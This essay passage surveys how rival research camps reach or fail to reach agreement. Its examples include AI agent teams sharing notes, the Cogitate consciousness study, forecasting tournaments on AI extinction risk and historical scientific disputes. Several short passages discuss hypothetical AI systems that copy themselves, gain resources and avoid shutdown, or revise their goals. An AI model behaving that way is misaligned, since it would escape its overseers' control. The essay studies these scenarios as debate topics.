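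*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains from sharing. It compared teams of agents that shared notes and results against the best of an equal number of agents working independently. One test used 25 unfamiliar games whose rules the agents had to discover. Park and colleagues chose an older model because newer ones now solve these games easily. Teams of five completed 8.0 per cent of games, against 2.2 per cent for the best of five independent agents, and it took 33 independent agents to match a team. The gain came from only four games. In one of them, no single agent succeeded in 64 attempts, but teams succeeded 65 per cent of the time.

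Agents on another task wrote programs to pack irregular shapes into a small rectangle. One agent suggested placing each piece where it touched the most others, but its version was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent rebuilt the idea from a message and made it fast enough to be useful, and a third extended it to count contact with the walls. The team's program filled 94.5 per cent of the space on average, compared with 88.3 per cent for the best of 60 agents working alone.

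Park and colleagues told each agent in these teams to claim a different approach at the start, to adopt another agent's approach only when it was clearly better, and to keep some variation of its own even then. The benefits of sharing took time to appear. When the task was to shrink an image classifier, the independent agents led for about the first hour of a 96-hour run. In two of the games, a five-agent team whose members each had only a fifth of the usual number of moves did worse than a single agent with the full number.

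Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight of Teamwork*, found much less benefit. Their agents tried to work out a formula from five rows of data, and every arrangement received 50 calls to the model per problem. With a small model, ten independent agents making five attempts each had about a fifth of the error of one agent making 50, averaged in proportional terms. On a typical problem, though, the error fell by only about 22 per cent. Five agents that passed ideas around a ring had roughly twice the error of five independent agents. Letting all five see one another's work made no clear difference. The model was weak at the task, and even with ten agents it did better than guessing the average value on only 38 of 100 problems.

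Other results from 2026 are similarly mixed:

- In *AutoScientists* (2026), six isolated agents improved a language model less than a team that shared its results. The isolated agents ran 50 experiments and the team ran 71, which may explain some of the gap. But the isolated agents also ended up with solutions that were incompatible with one another.
- *Ask on Demand* (2026) reports better performance on two tests when agents consulted colleagues only as they needed help.
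- In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), sharing put a team 13 per cent ahead of separate agents on one task and slightly behind on another. Progress slowed with or without sharing while agents kept their full working history. This resembles the effect of saved routes on Bernstein and colleagues' volunteers.

### Searching without an agreed score

The main limit of the experiments with people is that every participant saw a score and had no reason to dispute it, whereas researchers without shared standards have no such score. Derex and Boyd's pairs could work apart for half the game and still recognise immediately that a visitor had a better remedy. Players also had little invested in either path after half an hour.

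Some of the AI experiments suggest that sharing helps less when agents lack a reliable score for their work. Park and colleagues also tried a set of computer tasks in which agents could not reliably tell which of two unfinished solutions was better. On these tasks, a team of two beat a single agent but did no better than two independent agents. Shi and colleagues' agents received no automatic report of how well their formulas fitted the data, which may be one reason sharing helped them so little. However, the two studies also used very different models and tasks.

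Shi and colleagues then changed the rule for choosing a group's final answer but kept the proposed formulas the same. When they chose the best-fitting formula from the whole search, fully connected agents scored about the same as independent ones. When they chose only from the last round, the fully connected agents had more than five times the error of the independent ones. Two camps using different rules could therefore look at the same work and disagree about which way of organising research had done better.

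Bernstein and colleagues' isolated groups found the shortest route in 44 per cent of trials, but the experimenters compared the members' routes for them. If only one member had found the shortest route each time, and the group had to pick one of its three routes without knowing their lengths, it would have picked the shortest in only about 15 per cent of trials.

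## Organised attempts to bring rival camps to agreement

Players in the laboratory games could see at once whose remedy or route was better. Researchers in a divided field have to design a test to compare their theories, and people who have spent their careers on opposing sides may not do so unless somebody organises it. One way to organise it is an adversarial collaboration, in which rival camps design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count against each. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was recommending this method by 2003.

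For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 of these projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About a third said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, a quarter said that nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody thought the results favoured the other side more than their own, and five people complained that their opponents had moved too little. These figures may overstate how often beliefs change, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

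### A joint test of two theories of consciousness

Research on consciousness is deeply divided. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 biological theories and a broader 2024 count of more than 200. Two of the most prominent are global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory (IIT). According to workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it across a wide network in a burst of activity called ignition. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to that network. IIT identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, measured by a quantity called phi. Its supporters expect the network with the highest phi to lie mainly at the back of the cortex.

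Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory joined neutral researchers in the Cogitate Consortium to find predictions on which the two theories differed. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), including members of both camps, published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions…*. The plan set out what results would count as passing or failing, how much each prediction mattered, and how everyone would interpret the possible outcomes.

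Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). The 256 participants viewed clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each, and looked for particular targets. This let the researchers separate brain activity due to the task from activity due to simply seeing an image. They recorded 120 people with functional MRI, which locates brain activity well but tracks it slowly, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which is much faster but locates activity less precisely. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

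Neutral teams collected and analysed all the data. For the two methods that used healthy volunteers, they refined the analysis on a third of the participants and then applied it to the rest.

| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Mainly at the back, and adding the front does not help | The prefrontal cortex must carry it | The back revealed an image's category and orientation; the front revealed category but little or no orientation |
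| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image, at the back | A burst in the front when the image appears and another when it goes | Some activity at the back lasted; the front responded only when the image appeared |
| Which areas synchronise? | Early visual areas with areas that respond to faces or objects, for as long as the image lasts | Those same face and object areas with the prefrontal cortex, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory |

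Workspace theory did worst at predicting what happens when an image disappears. Because a person's experience changes when a blank screen replaces a face, the theory predicted a second burst of prefrontal activity at that moment. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. Insensitive equipment is a poor explanation, because the same analysis found the pattern at ten electrodes elsewhere, and many prefrontal electrodes responded strongly when images first appeared. Prefrontal activity also did not indicate which particular face or object a person was looking at.

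IIT's main failed prediction was lasting synchronisation at the back of the brain. This test was weaker, since the researchers had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Using a second, exploratory measure, they found brief links between early visual areas and the areas that respond to objects, whereas IIT predicts lasting ones. They also found the brief prefrontal links that workspace theory predicts.

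IIT passed the agreed test of how long activity lasts, but the test was lenient, because a single feature of the image was enough to pass. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain recorded activity that tracked how long an image was shown. Information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen. IIT's success on the first question also gives the theory little support, because the consortium had classed that prediction as non-critical for IIT, and many other theories make it too.

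Neither camp gave up its theory. IIT's supporters counted the first two predictions as successes and accepted that the data did not support the third. They took the overall result to show that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness and that broadcasting is unnecessary. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that workspace theorists published their own reading of the same data. A defender of either theory could object that every image was visible, so the experiment never compared images people saw with images they missed. Ferrante and colleagues replied that clear images were the right choice for testing whether a proposed mechanism is necessary, because nobody can blame a failure on a weak signal.

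The design made it easy for both camps to continue their programmes. Nobody knew how to directly test the mathematical core of IIT or the computational core of workspace theory, so the consortium tested claims about where in the brain each process happens. A theorist can revise those claims and keep the core, much as Lakatos's Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and looks for another planet. The consortium, which took its approach from Lakatos, declined to name a winner.

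### The pseudoscience letter

After the consortium presented its first results in June 2023, some news reports described IIT as a leading and well-tested theory. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. They argued that the experiment had tested predictions some supporters had made about the brain, but not the theory's central claims. They also objected to the theory's implications, including that an idle grid of logic gates could be conscious.

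Some people who doubted the theory still thought the label unfair. The philosopher David Chalmers, a member of the consortium, accepted that IIT had many problems but considered the charge disproportionate and damaging to the whole field. The argument continued in 2025 in *Nature Neuroscience*, where Giulio Tononi, who devised IIT, and his colleagues described it as a clash between two paradigms. They begin with the properties of experience and ask what kind of physical system could have them, whereas most of their critics begin with what the brain computes.

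More data of the same kind could not settle this dispute, because the signatories could accept every measurement in the study and still question whether tests of brain regions can support a theory like IIT at all. But the consortium had acknowledged the same limitation for both theories. If leaving its core untested makes a theory pseudoscience, workspace theory has a similar problem, so the critics needed further reasons for singling out IIT.

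A later paper, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), sets out experiments that would extend the tests to monkeys and mice. Its authors again include supporters of both theories. The experiments could record individual neurons, which the human study did not do.

### Forecasters who disagree about AI risk

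The Forecasting Research Institute has tried something similar with people who disagree about whether AI will destroy humanity. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which 169 people made forecasts and had incentives to write arguments that would improve other people's forecasts. About half were experts on various dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

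Critics suggested that the two groups had not engaged with each other seriously enough. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project over eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Participants argued on a private forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks, usually with a moderator. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

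| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Average estimate at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Average estimate at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their average fell, so they did not clearly move towards the other side. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Only one mentioned a consideration of the kind the groups had been debating, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. There was no comparison group that followed the same news but skipped the discussions,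 so nobody can say how much the discussions contributed.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main problem, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned group's list of its own best arguments, which was that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own leading argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

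These two arguments have the same form but lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that five independent events each have a 50 per cent chance of going well. The risk of extinction is about 3 per cent if all five must go wrong for humanity to die out, but about 97 per cent if all five must go right for humanity to survive. Two people could therefore agree on the odds of every event and still reach very different estimates of the risk, because they disagree about whether extinction or survival requires all five.

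### Why near-term questions closed so little of the gap

The participants also looked for cruxes, which in this project meant questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's beliefs about 2100. They and the organisers collected about 250 ideas, made quick forecasts on 33 and studied four in depth. The crux that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that a system could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

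This is partly because people with consistent beliefs cannot expect to change their minds in a particular direction. If they did, they would already have changed them. For example, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can expect at most a 10 per cent chance of seeing evidence that would raise that estimate to 1 per cent.

A similar limit applies to the gap between two people. Suppose both think a question has a 20 per cent chance of being answered yes. The concerned person would move from 25 per cent to 45 on a yes and 20 on a no, and the sceptic from 0.1 per cent to 0.3 on a yes and 0.05 on a no. The gap would be 44.7 points after a yes and 19.95 after a no. Weighted by the chance of each answer, the average is 24.9 points, the same as the gap before the question was answered.

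The average gap can shrink if the two people assign different probabilities to a yes. Suppose the concerned person thinks a yes has a 50 per cent chance, and would move to 35 per cent after a yes and 15 per cent after a no. If the sceptic is right that the chance of a yes is 20 per cent, the average gap falls to 18.9 points. In the 2022 tournament, however, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI progress but disagreed about extinction. Better near-term questions may exist, but they can do little to narrow the gap between people who already expect the same answers.

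The two groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. The questions the concerned participants found most informative were mainly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that visibly sought power. The sceptics doubted that arguments with several theoretical steps were much use for forecasting, but the concerned participants gave them more weight. A theoretical result that persuaded the concerned participants might therefore not persuade the sceptics. Each group also found it very informative to know whether its own peers would change their minds, which suggests that persuading a few respected members might have more influence than persuading average ones.

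Some of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a median 90 per cent chance, and the concerned group 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of work. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction and a great fall in population or well-being. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. People who disagree mainly about dates may agree on more policies than their estimates for 2100 suggest. Several sceptics said even a 1 per cent risk was far too high.

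### What the first results showed

Some of the tournament's predictions can now be checked against outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
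| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes favour the experts' forecasts, but by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 that would apply if they were independent, because one unexpectedly fast improvement in language models explains all of them. The experts made larger errors than the superforecasters on green technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

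The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each person's accuracy with their beliefs about long-term risk and found no significant relationship. This weakens the argument, made by another reader of the 2023 results, that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is strong evidence against a complicated case for AI risk. Those records mostly covered questions about the next year or two, and the same kind of forecaster then gave a 2.3 per cent chance to something that happened within three years. The scores do not show that the concerned side is right either, because someone can predict benchmark results well and still be wrong about whether capable systems will be dangerous.

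### A disagreement that two people located and could not remove

Karnofsky's exchange with Soares had only two participants, and both already knew the field well. It began with comments that Soares wrote on one of Karnofsky's drafts and later published as *Truth and Advantage*. They wrote to each other on Slack, then revised Karnofsky's summary until both were reasonably happy with it. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Karnofsky says that the summary probably took longer than the exchange, and that he often finds working on a summary like this a good way to uncover misunderstandings.

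They agreed that a powerful system would be dangerous if it sought resources and did not reliably avoid obvious harm, and that pushing systems hard to achieve impressive results would probably produce such a system. To find where they disagreed, Karnofsky proposed an unusually safe kind of training. Developers would start with a model about a thousand times larger than GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and train it slightly further to imitate one human alignment researcher.

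Karnofsky said that if this method had at least a 20 per cent chance of producing a safe and powerful system, the world might get lucky, but if the chance was 10 per cent or less, the field would need a major advance. Soares thought failure very likely because original research, in his view, requires reflection that might lead a system to revise its goals.

Karnofsky then asked where Soares's confidence came from. Soares described an imaginary game in which one player suggests how the system might turn dangerous and the other names training data that would have prevented it. He had played both sides in his head. He admitted that all the moves were invented and that the players would struggle to agree on whose were less believable. Karnofsky had no way to check these games, and he doubted that Soares had thought the matter through as well as Soares believed. He also recalled that several machine-learning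 researchers, including Christiano, seemed to understand the argument and reject it.

A reader of *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* suspected that the two sides disagreed because they had different views of how research works. According to this reader, Soares believes that the slowest step is noticing that a theory is wrong and letting it go. The reader thought that finding useful ideas was harder, and that replacing the faulty ones was then fairly quick. People form such views over years of doing research, which may be why a few weeks of careful writing clarified the dispute but changed neither man's position much.

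### What the camps gain without agreeing

Most of the people in Isch and colleagues' survey thought their joint study was better than their other work, and none thought it was worse. Nearly all would take part in another, although a third of those had reservations. People tend to think well of work they put a lot of effort into, but some of the benefits were concrete. One participant discovered that their team's sharp conflict with an existing model came partly from a choice in the team's own analysis. Arbiters could see that each team, working alone, would have chosen methods that led it to confidently conclude the opposite of the other. Groups that work separately may therefore create some of their disagreements through their choice of methods, and may not find out until they have to agree on a method.

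Designing a fair test is harder when the theories are about different things. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025), a paper from another adversarial collaboration on consciousness, connects this difficulty with the pre-paradigmatic phase of a science. An experiment that directly tests one theory may concern only a side issue for the others. Supporters of those other theories must then add assumptions to make a prediction, and they have little confidence in it. If the organisers insist on a test for which every theory has a prediction, the test they choose may matter little to any of the theories.

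The consortium has released its data, including *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* (2026), so that researchers outside the original camps can use the recordings to examine theories that had no part in the design.

Written predictions also make it harder for people to revise their positions unnoticed. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet Chalmers that researchers would identify the neural basis of consciousness within 25 years, as Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* recalls. Koch, by then a prominent supporter of IIT, conceded in 2023. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, propose making such bets routine. Rival schools would negotiate bets on the issues that divide them, with their reputations at stake, and keep "Lakatosian scorecards"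 to encourage losers to honour the bets.

A bet sets a deadline, which Lakatos's test lacked, but it also needs a way to decide who won. Most of the cruxes from the 2023 project have written rules for resolving them by 2030. Karnofsky listed papers to set a standard that he thought should change Soares's mind if AI systems met it, but there was no agreed judge.

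## How earlier fields settled on an approach

The disputes over electricity in the 1740s and over whether continents move in the 1920s both ended without an appointed judge. Histories of such fields cover decades, which no laboratory game or tournament can, and the people in them had careers at stake. But these accounts often come from the winners, which makes them weaker evidence.

### Electricity and the Leyden jar

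Kuhn's main example of a field before its first paradigm was the study of electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century. He sorted its researchers into three groups by their theories. The first treated attraction as basic, explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound, and put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had discovered in 1729. The second thought attraction and repulsion were equally basic but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. The third started from conduction and pictured electricity as a fluid that runs through wires, but had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion.

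The Leyden jar gave all electrical experimenters the same new problem. In 1745 and 1746 Ewald von Kleist in Pomerania and Pieter van Musschenbroek in Leiden independently found that a glass jar of water, with a wire leading into it from an electrical machine, could store enough charge to give a violent shock. Experimenters normally stood an object on glass or wax to charge it, because otherwise the charge leaked away. But the jar charged well only when somebody held it or otherwise connected its outside to the ground.

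Benjamin Franklin, a newcomer working in Philadelphia, explained this within a few years. He supposed that every object normally contains a certain amount of electrical fluid. Charging the jar adds fluid to the inner surface of the glass. The fluid can't pass through the glass, but the surplus repels an equal amount from the outer surface, which must have a path away from the jar. Franklin hung a cork between two wires, one connected to each surface, and it swung back and forth, carrying a little charge each time, until the jar was discharged. He also charged one jar with the fluid driven off the outside of another.

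Most electrical researchers adopted Franklin's approach during the 1750s and 1760s. His chief opponent, the French physicist Jean-Antoine Nollet, believed that electrical matter streams in and out of charged bodies and can pass through glass. Nollet published a book of letters against Franklin in 1753 and died in 1770 without changing his mind. Franklin wrote in his autobiography that Nollet was by then the last of his sect, apart from one pupil.

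Franklin's theory won even though it plainly failed to explain why two objects that both lack electrical fluid repel each other. Franz Aepinus repaired it in 1759 by assuming that ordinary matter repels itself. Others assumed two fluids instead, and physicists disagreed about the number of fluids for decades. They could still work together because both versions predicted the same results for Leyden jars and wires.

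### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. He pointed to the matching coasts of Africa and South America, to rock formations that seem to continue from one to the other, and to fossils of the same small freshwater reptile on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists thought animals had crossed on land bridges that later sank. They also objected that no known force could move a continent. The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that the forces Wegener had proposed, the tides and the Earth's rotation, were far too weak. Wegener also badly overestimated the speed, thinking that Greenland was moving west by many metres a year, when continents move only a few centimetres a year.

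A small minority continued to support continental drift. Around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents inside the Earth might carry the continents, and Alexander du Toit went on collecting matching rocks from South Africa and South America. In the 1950s some British geophysicists came to accept drift after studying old rocks, which preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time they formed. European and North American rocks seemed to indicate different positions for the magnetic pole, but the mismatch largely disappeared if the Atlantic had once been closed.

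The evidence that convinced most of the others came from the sea floor, where surveys had found long stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism in the rock. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges, records the direction of Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and then moves away on both sides. Because the field reverses from time to time, the stripes on one side of a ridge should mirror those on the other. Lawrence Morley had the same idea in Canada, but two journals rejected his paper.

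This theory made exact predictions. Geologists had used lava on land to date the latest magnetic reversal to about 700,000 years ago. If the sea floor moves away from a ridge at 4 centimetres a year, the magnetic stripes should change about 28 kilometres from it on each side. In 1966 researchers at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory published measurements across a Pacific ridge that were almost perfectly symmetrical and fitted the dated reversals. Lamont had been a centre of opposition to drift, so it was hard to accuse its scientists of wishful thinking.

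Most earth scientists came to accept continental drift within about five years, more than half a century after Wegener proposed it. Wegener had died in 1930. Jeffreys lived until 1989 and never accepted it. Most of the people who collected the decisive data had not set out to test drift. They used magnetometers developed from wartime submarine detectors, and the US Navy paid for much of the ocean mapping for its own reasons.

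### Peptic ulcers and an influential study

Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. Šešelja and Straßer's *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* summarises the usual history, in which researchers pursued two explanations in parallel from the late nineteenth century, stomach acid and bacteria. In this account, the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people in 1954 and found no bacteria in their stomach linings, which led researchers to abandon the bacterial hypothesis for thirty years. Palmer had used a stain that shows this kind of bacterium poorly. Zollman used the story as his example of misleading results spreading too widely.

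Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether there had been a bacterial programme for Palmer to end. They searched PubMed for English-language articles on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953 and analysed the text of 162. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, three of them just as an item in a list. Words containing "acid" appeared in 145.

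Radomski and colleagues also counted articles in the whole database that mentioned peptic ulcers together with certain other words. The table includes vagotomy, an operation that cuts the nerve controlling acid secretion.

| Also mentioned | 1943–1953 | 1954–1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Words beginning "bacter-" | 10 | 13 |
| Words beginning "acid-" | 71 | 136 |
| Vagotomy | 234 | 205 |
| All articles mentioning peptic ulcers | 2,579 | 3,251 |

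Articles that mentioned bacteria made up about 0.4 per cent of the total both before and after Palmer's study. Most of the ten earlier articles were not about bacteria as a cause of ulcers. Radomski and colleagues concluded that researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before 1954. This would also explain why nobody publicly corrected Palmer's method, although a 1940 paper he cited contained a warning about the stain.

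The bacterial programme seems to have faded for several reasons. Edward Rosenow, its best-known advocate, blamed ulcers on streptococci that spread from the teeth and tonsils, and advised surgeons to remove the sources of infection. Others could not reproduce his results, and his treatment was dangerous. Meanwhile, vagotomy appeared to work. Ulcers also became much more common among soldiers during the Second World War, which encouraged doctors to blame stress. Many researchers no longer thought they were choosing between two theories, because they expected ulcers to have several causes at once.

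The textual study covers only one database and one language, and computers rather than people indexed 80 of the 186 search results, so it may have missed some relevant papers. Radomski and colleagues also did not look at grant applications, which might reveal researchers who wanted to study bacteria but could not get funding. But their evidence is much better than the earlier evidence for Palmer's influence, most of which goes back to the recollections of the scientists who revived the bacterial hypothesis.

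Those scientists were Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, who noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples in 1979, and his younger colleague Barry Marshall. They did not belong to an existing rival school. By the 1970s flexible endoscopes had made fresh stomach tissue samples easy to obtain, and Marshall and Warren grew the bacterium in 1982. Later trials showed that ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking acid-reducing drugs, but seldom did once antibiotics had cleared the infection.

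Doctors and patients on every side cared whether ulcers came back, so this result was hard to dismiss. Even so, according to *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses*, general acceptance came only with a 1994 statement from the US National Institutes of Health, ten years after Warren and Marshall had implicated the bacterium. Tanenbaum's *Delayed gratification* (2005) reports that most doctors took longer still to prescribe antibiotics. A few researchers remain unpersuaded, and *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder* defends a version of the older view that stress causes ulcers.

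### Neural networks and symbolic AI

Early AI researchers disagreed about what they were trying to build. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces several rival schools to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell imitated human problem-solving, John McCarthy relied on formal logic, and Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited parts working together. All four practised symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols according to rules. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, instead built neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units.

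McCarthy described his colleagues much as Soares later described alignment researchers. He said they kept separate empires, and that when a discussion gave them an idea, "the real desire is to get off alone and work on it". Koch and Peterson argue that thirty years of working separately produced neither a shared theory nor a shared measure of progress.

The schools did not compete on equal terms. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) reports that a small symbolic group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75 per cent of the AI funding from two main military sources between 1964 and 1974. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert also published a proof that the simplest neural networks cannot perform certain basic tasks, such as responding when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single unit responds when the total weight of its active inputs exceeds a threshold t. To respond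 to either input alone, it needs both weights, w₁ and w₂, to be greater than t. It must not respond when neither input is on, so t cannot be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, and the unit wrongly responds when both are on.

Networks with an extra layer do not have this limitation, but many researchers took the proof to mean that the whole approach was hopeless. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that this became the official interpretation because symbolic AI was establishing itself as an institution and its supporters needed to justify its position. In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues popularised an effective way to train networks with an extra layer. Researchers rewrote the history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

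The symbolic programme lost its dominance in a contest that its funder arranged. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had given leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions, and by the mid-1980s it wanted to know what the grants were producing. Its managers introduced benchmarking, in which teams write programs for the same task and receive a score on data they have not seen. In 1987 a rule-based speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon competed against a statistical one from the company BBN. BBN's system, which used the kind of method that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", transcribed slightly more words correctly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical method won easily.

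BBN had used a different technique, so this contest did not vindicate neural networks. By the mid-1990s many machine-learning researchers preferred support vector machines, partly because training one is mathematically guaranteed to reach the lowest error it can achieve. Training a neural network may get stuck at a higher error, an objection that reviewers raised repeatedly. Cardon and colleagues describe the years from 1995 to 2007 as a time of rejected papers and very little institutional support. The small group around Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio relied on the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. When a leading conference rejected their papers in 2007, they took its participants to their own meeting at a Vancouver hotel.

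In 2012 Hinton's team entered a contest to identify objects in photographs and had an error rate more than ten percentage points below any competitor's. Their program, AlexNet, closely resembled a network LeCun had designed in 1989, but it had about 60 million adjustable parameters instead of 10,000. By then the team could train on graphics chips made for video games, and ImageNet, the contest's dataset, supplied over a million labelled pictures. A vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that senior people at the presentation objected that such a method could not work. When LeCun was asked how these models differed from those of the 1980s, he said they were exactly the same.

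Many opponents of deep learning changed their methods within a few years. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that changing minds took "striking results on a benchmark the community broadly understood". He thinks it might have taken many more years without ImageNet. Some advocates of symbolic methods, such as Gary Marcus, have argued for combining these with neural networks instead of conceding.

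Koch and Peterson think benchmarks also explain why the field then became so uniform. A benchmark lets people compare programs without agreeing on what intelligence is. But if journals and conferences mainly reward the highest score, the safest choice for researchers is to improve the current leader slightly. After 2012 the leader was a neural network, and its score rose reliably with more data and computing power, which large technology companies could best afford. In about 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018, Koch and Peterson found that work on neural networks grew very rapidly from 2013. Work on the other main methods stayed roughly level, so its share of the growing field fell.

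Benchmarks cannot be the whole explanation, because several families of methods flourished under them for about 25 years. Koch and Peterson acknowledge that these methods were about equally accurate during that time, and that reviewers also valued theory and efficient use of data. The field narrowed when one method scored far higher than the others on the measure that counted most. A later abstract on the same history, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, calls this a symbiosis, since benchmarks rewarded what large neural networks did best, and the networks were too opaque for reviewers to judge easily in other ways. No comparable field went without benchmarks, so nobody can say how much of the agreement would have happened without them. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* is more favourable to benchmarks and treats the success of deep learning as a triumph for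 them.

### Separating uranium in the Manhattan Project

The American project to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War needed uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. It is chemically almost identical to the rest, so engineers had to exploit its slightly lower weight. In May 1942 the project's leaders considered three ways to do this:

- spin uranium gas in a centrifuge, which pushes heavier molecules outwards;
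- pump the gas through porous barriers, which lighter molecules cross slightly more often (gaseous diffusion);
- send charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more sharply.

They were also considering two kinds of reactor that would make plutonium, another material for bombs. James Conant, one of the leaders, feared that if they dropped any of the five methods, they might unknowingly be choosing a slower one, so they decided to develop them all.

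Each separation method had serious problems. Even a perfect barrier multiplies the ratio of light to heavy uranium by only about 1.0043, so gaseous diffusion needs about 1,700 stages in a row to get from 0.7 to 90 per cent light uranium. For a long time nobody could make a suitable barrier. The magnetic machines worked sooner but produced very little. The leaders dropped the centrifuge in November 1942, after mechanical trouble. They built plants for the other two methods at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which cost roughly $500 million each.

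A fourth method came from outside the project. The physicist Philip Abelson, working for the US Navy, had been separating uranium in tall vertical pipes, hot on the inside and cold on the outside. In the spring of 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, learned of Abelson's progress. The pipes could never have produced bomb material by themselves, but Oppenheimer saw that they could supply the other plants with slightly enriched uranium. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, had a third plant built in a few months for about $16 million.

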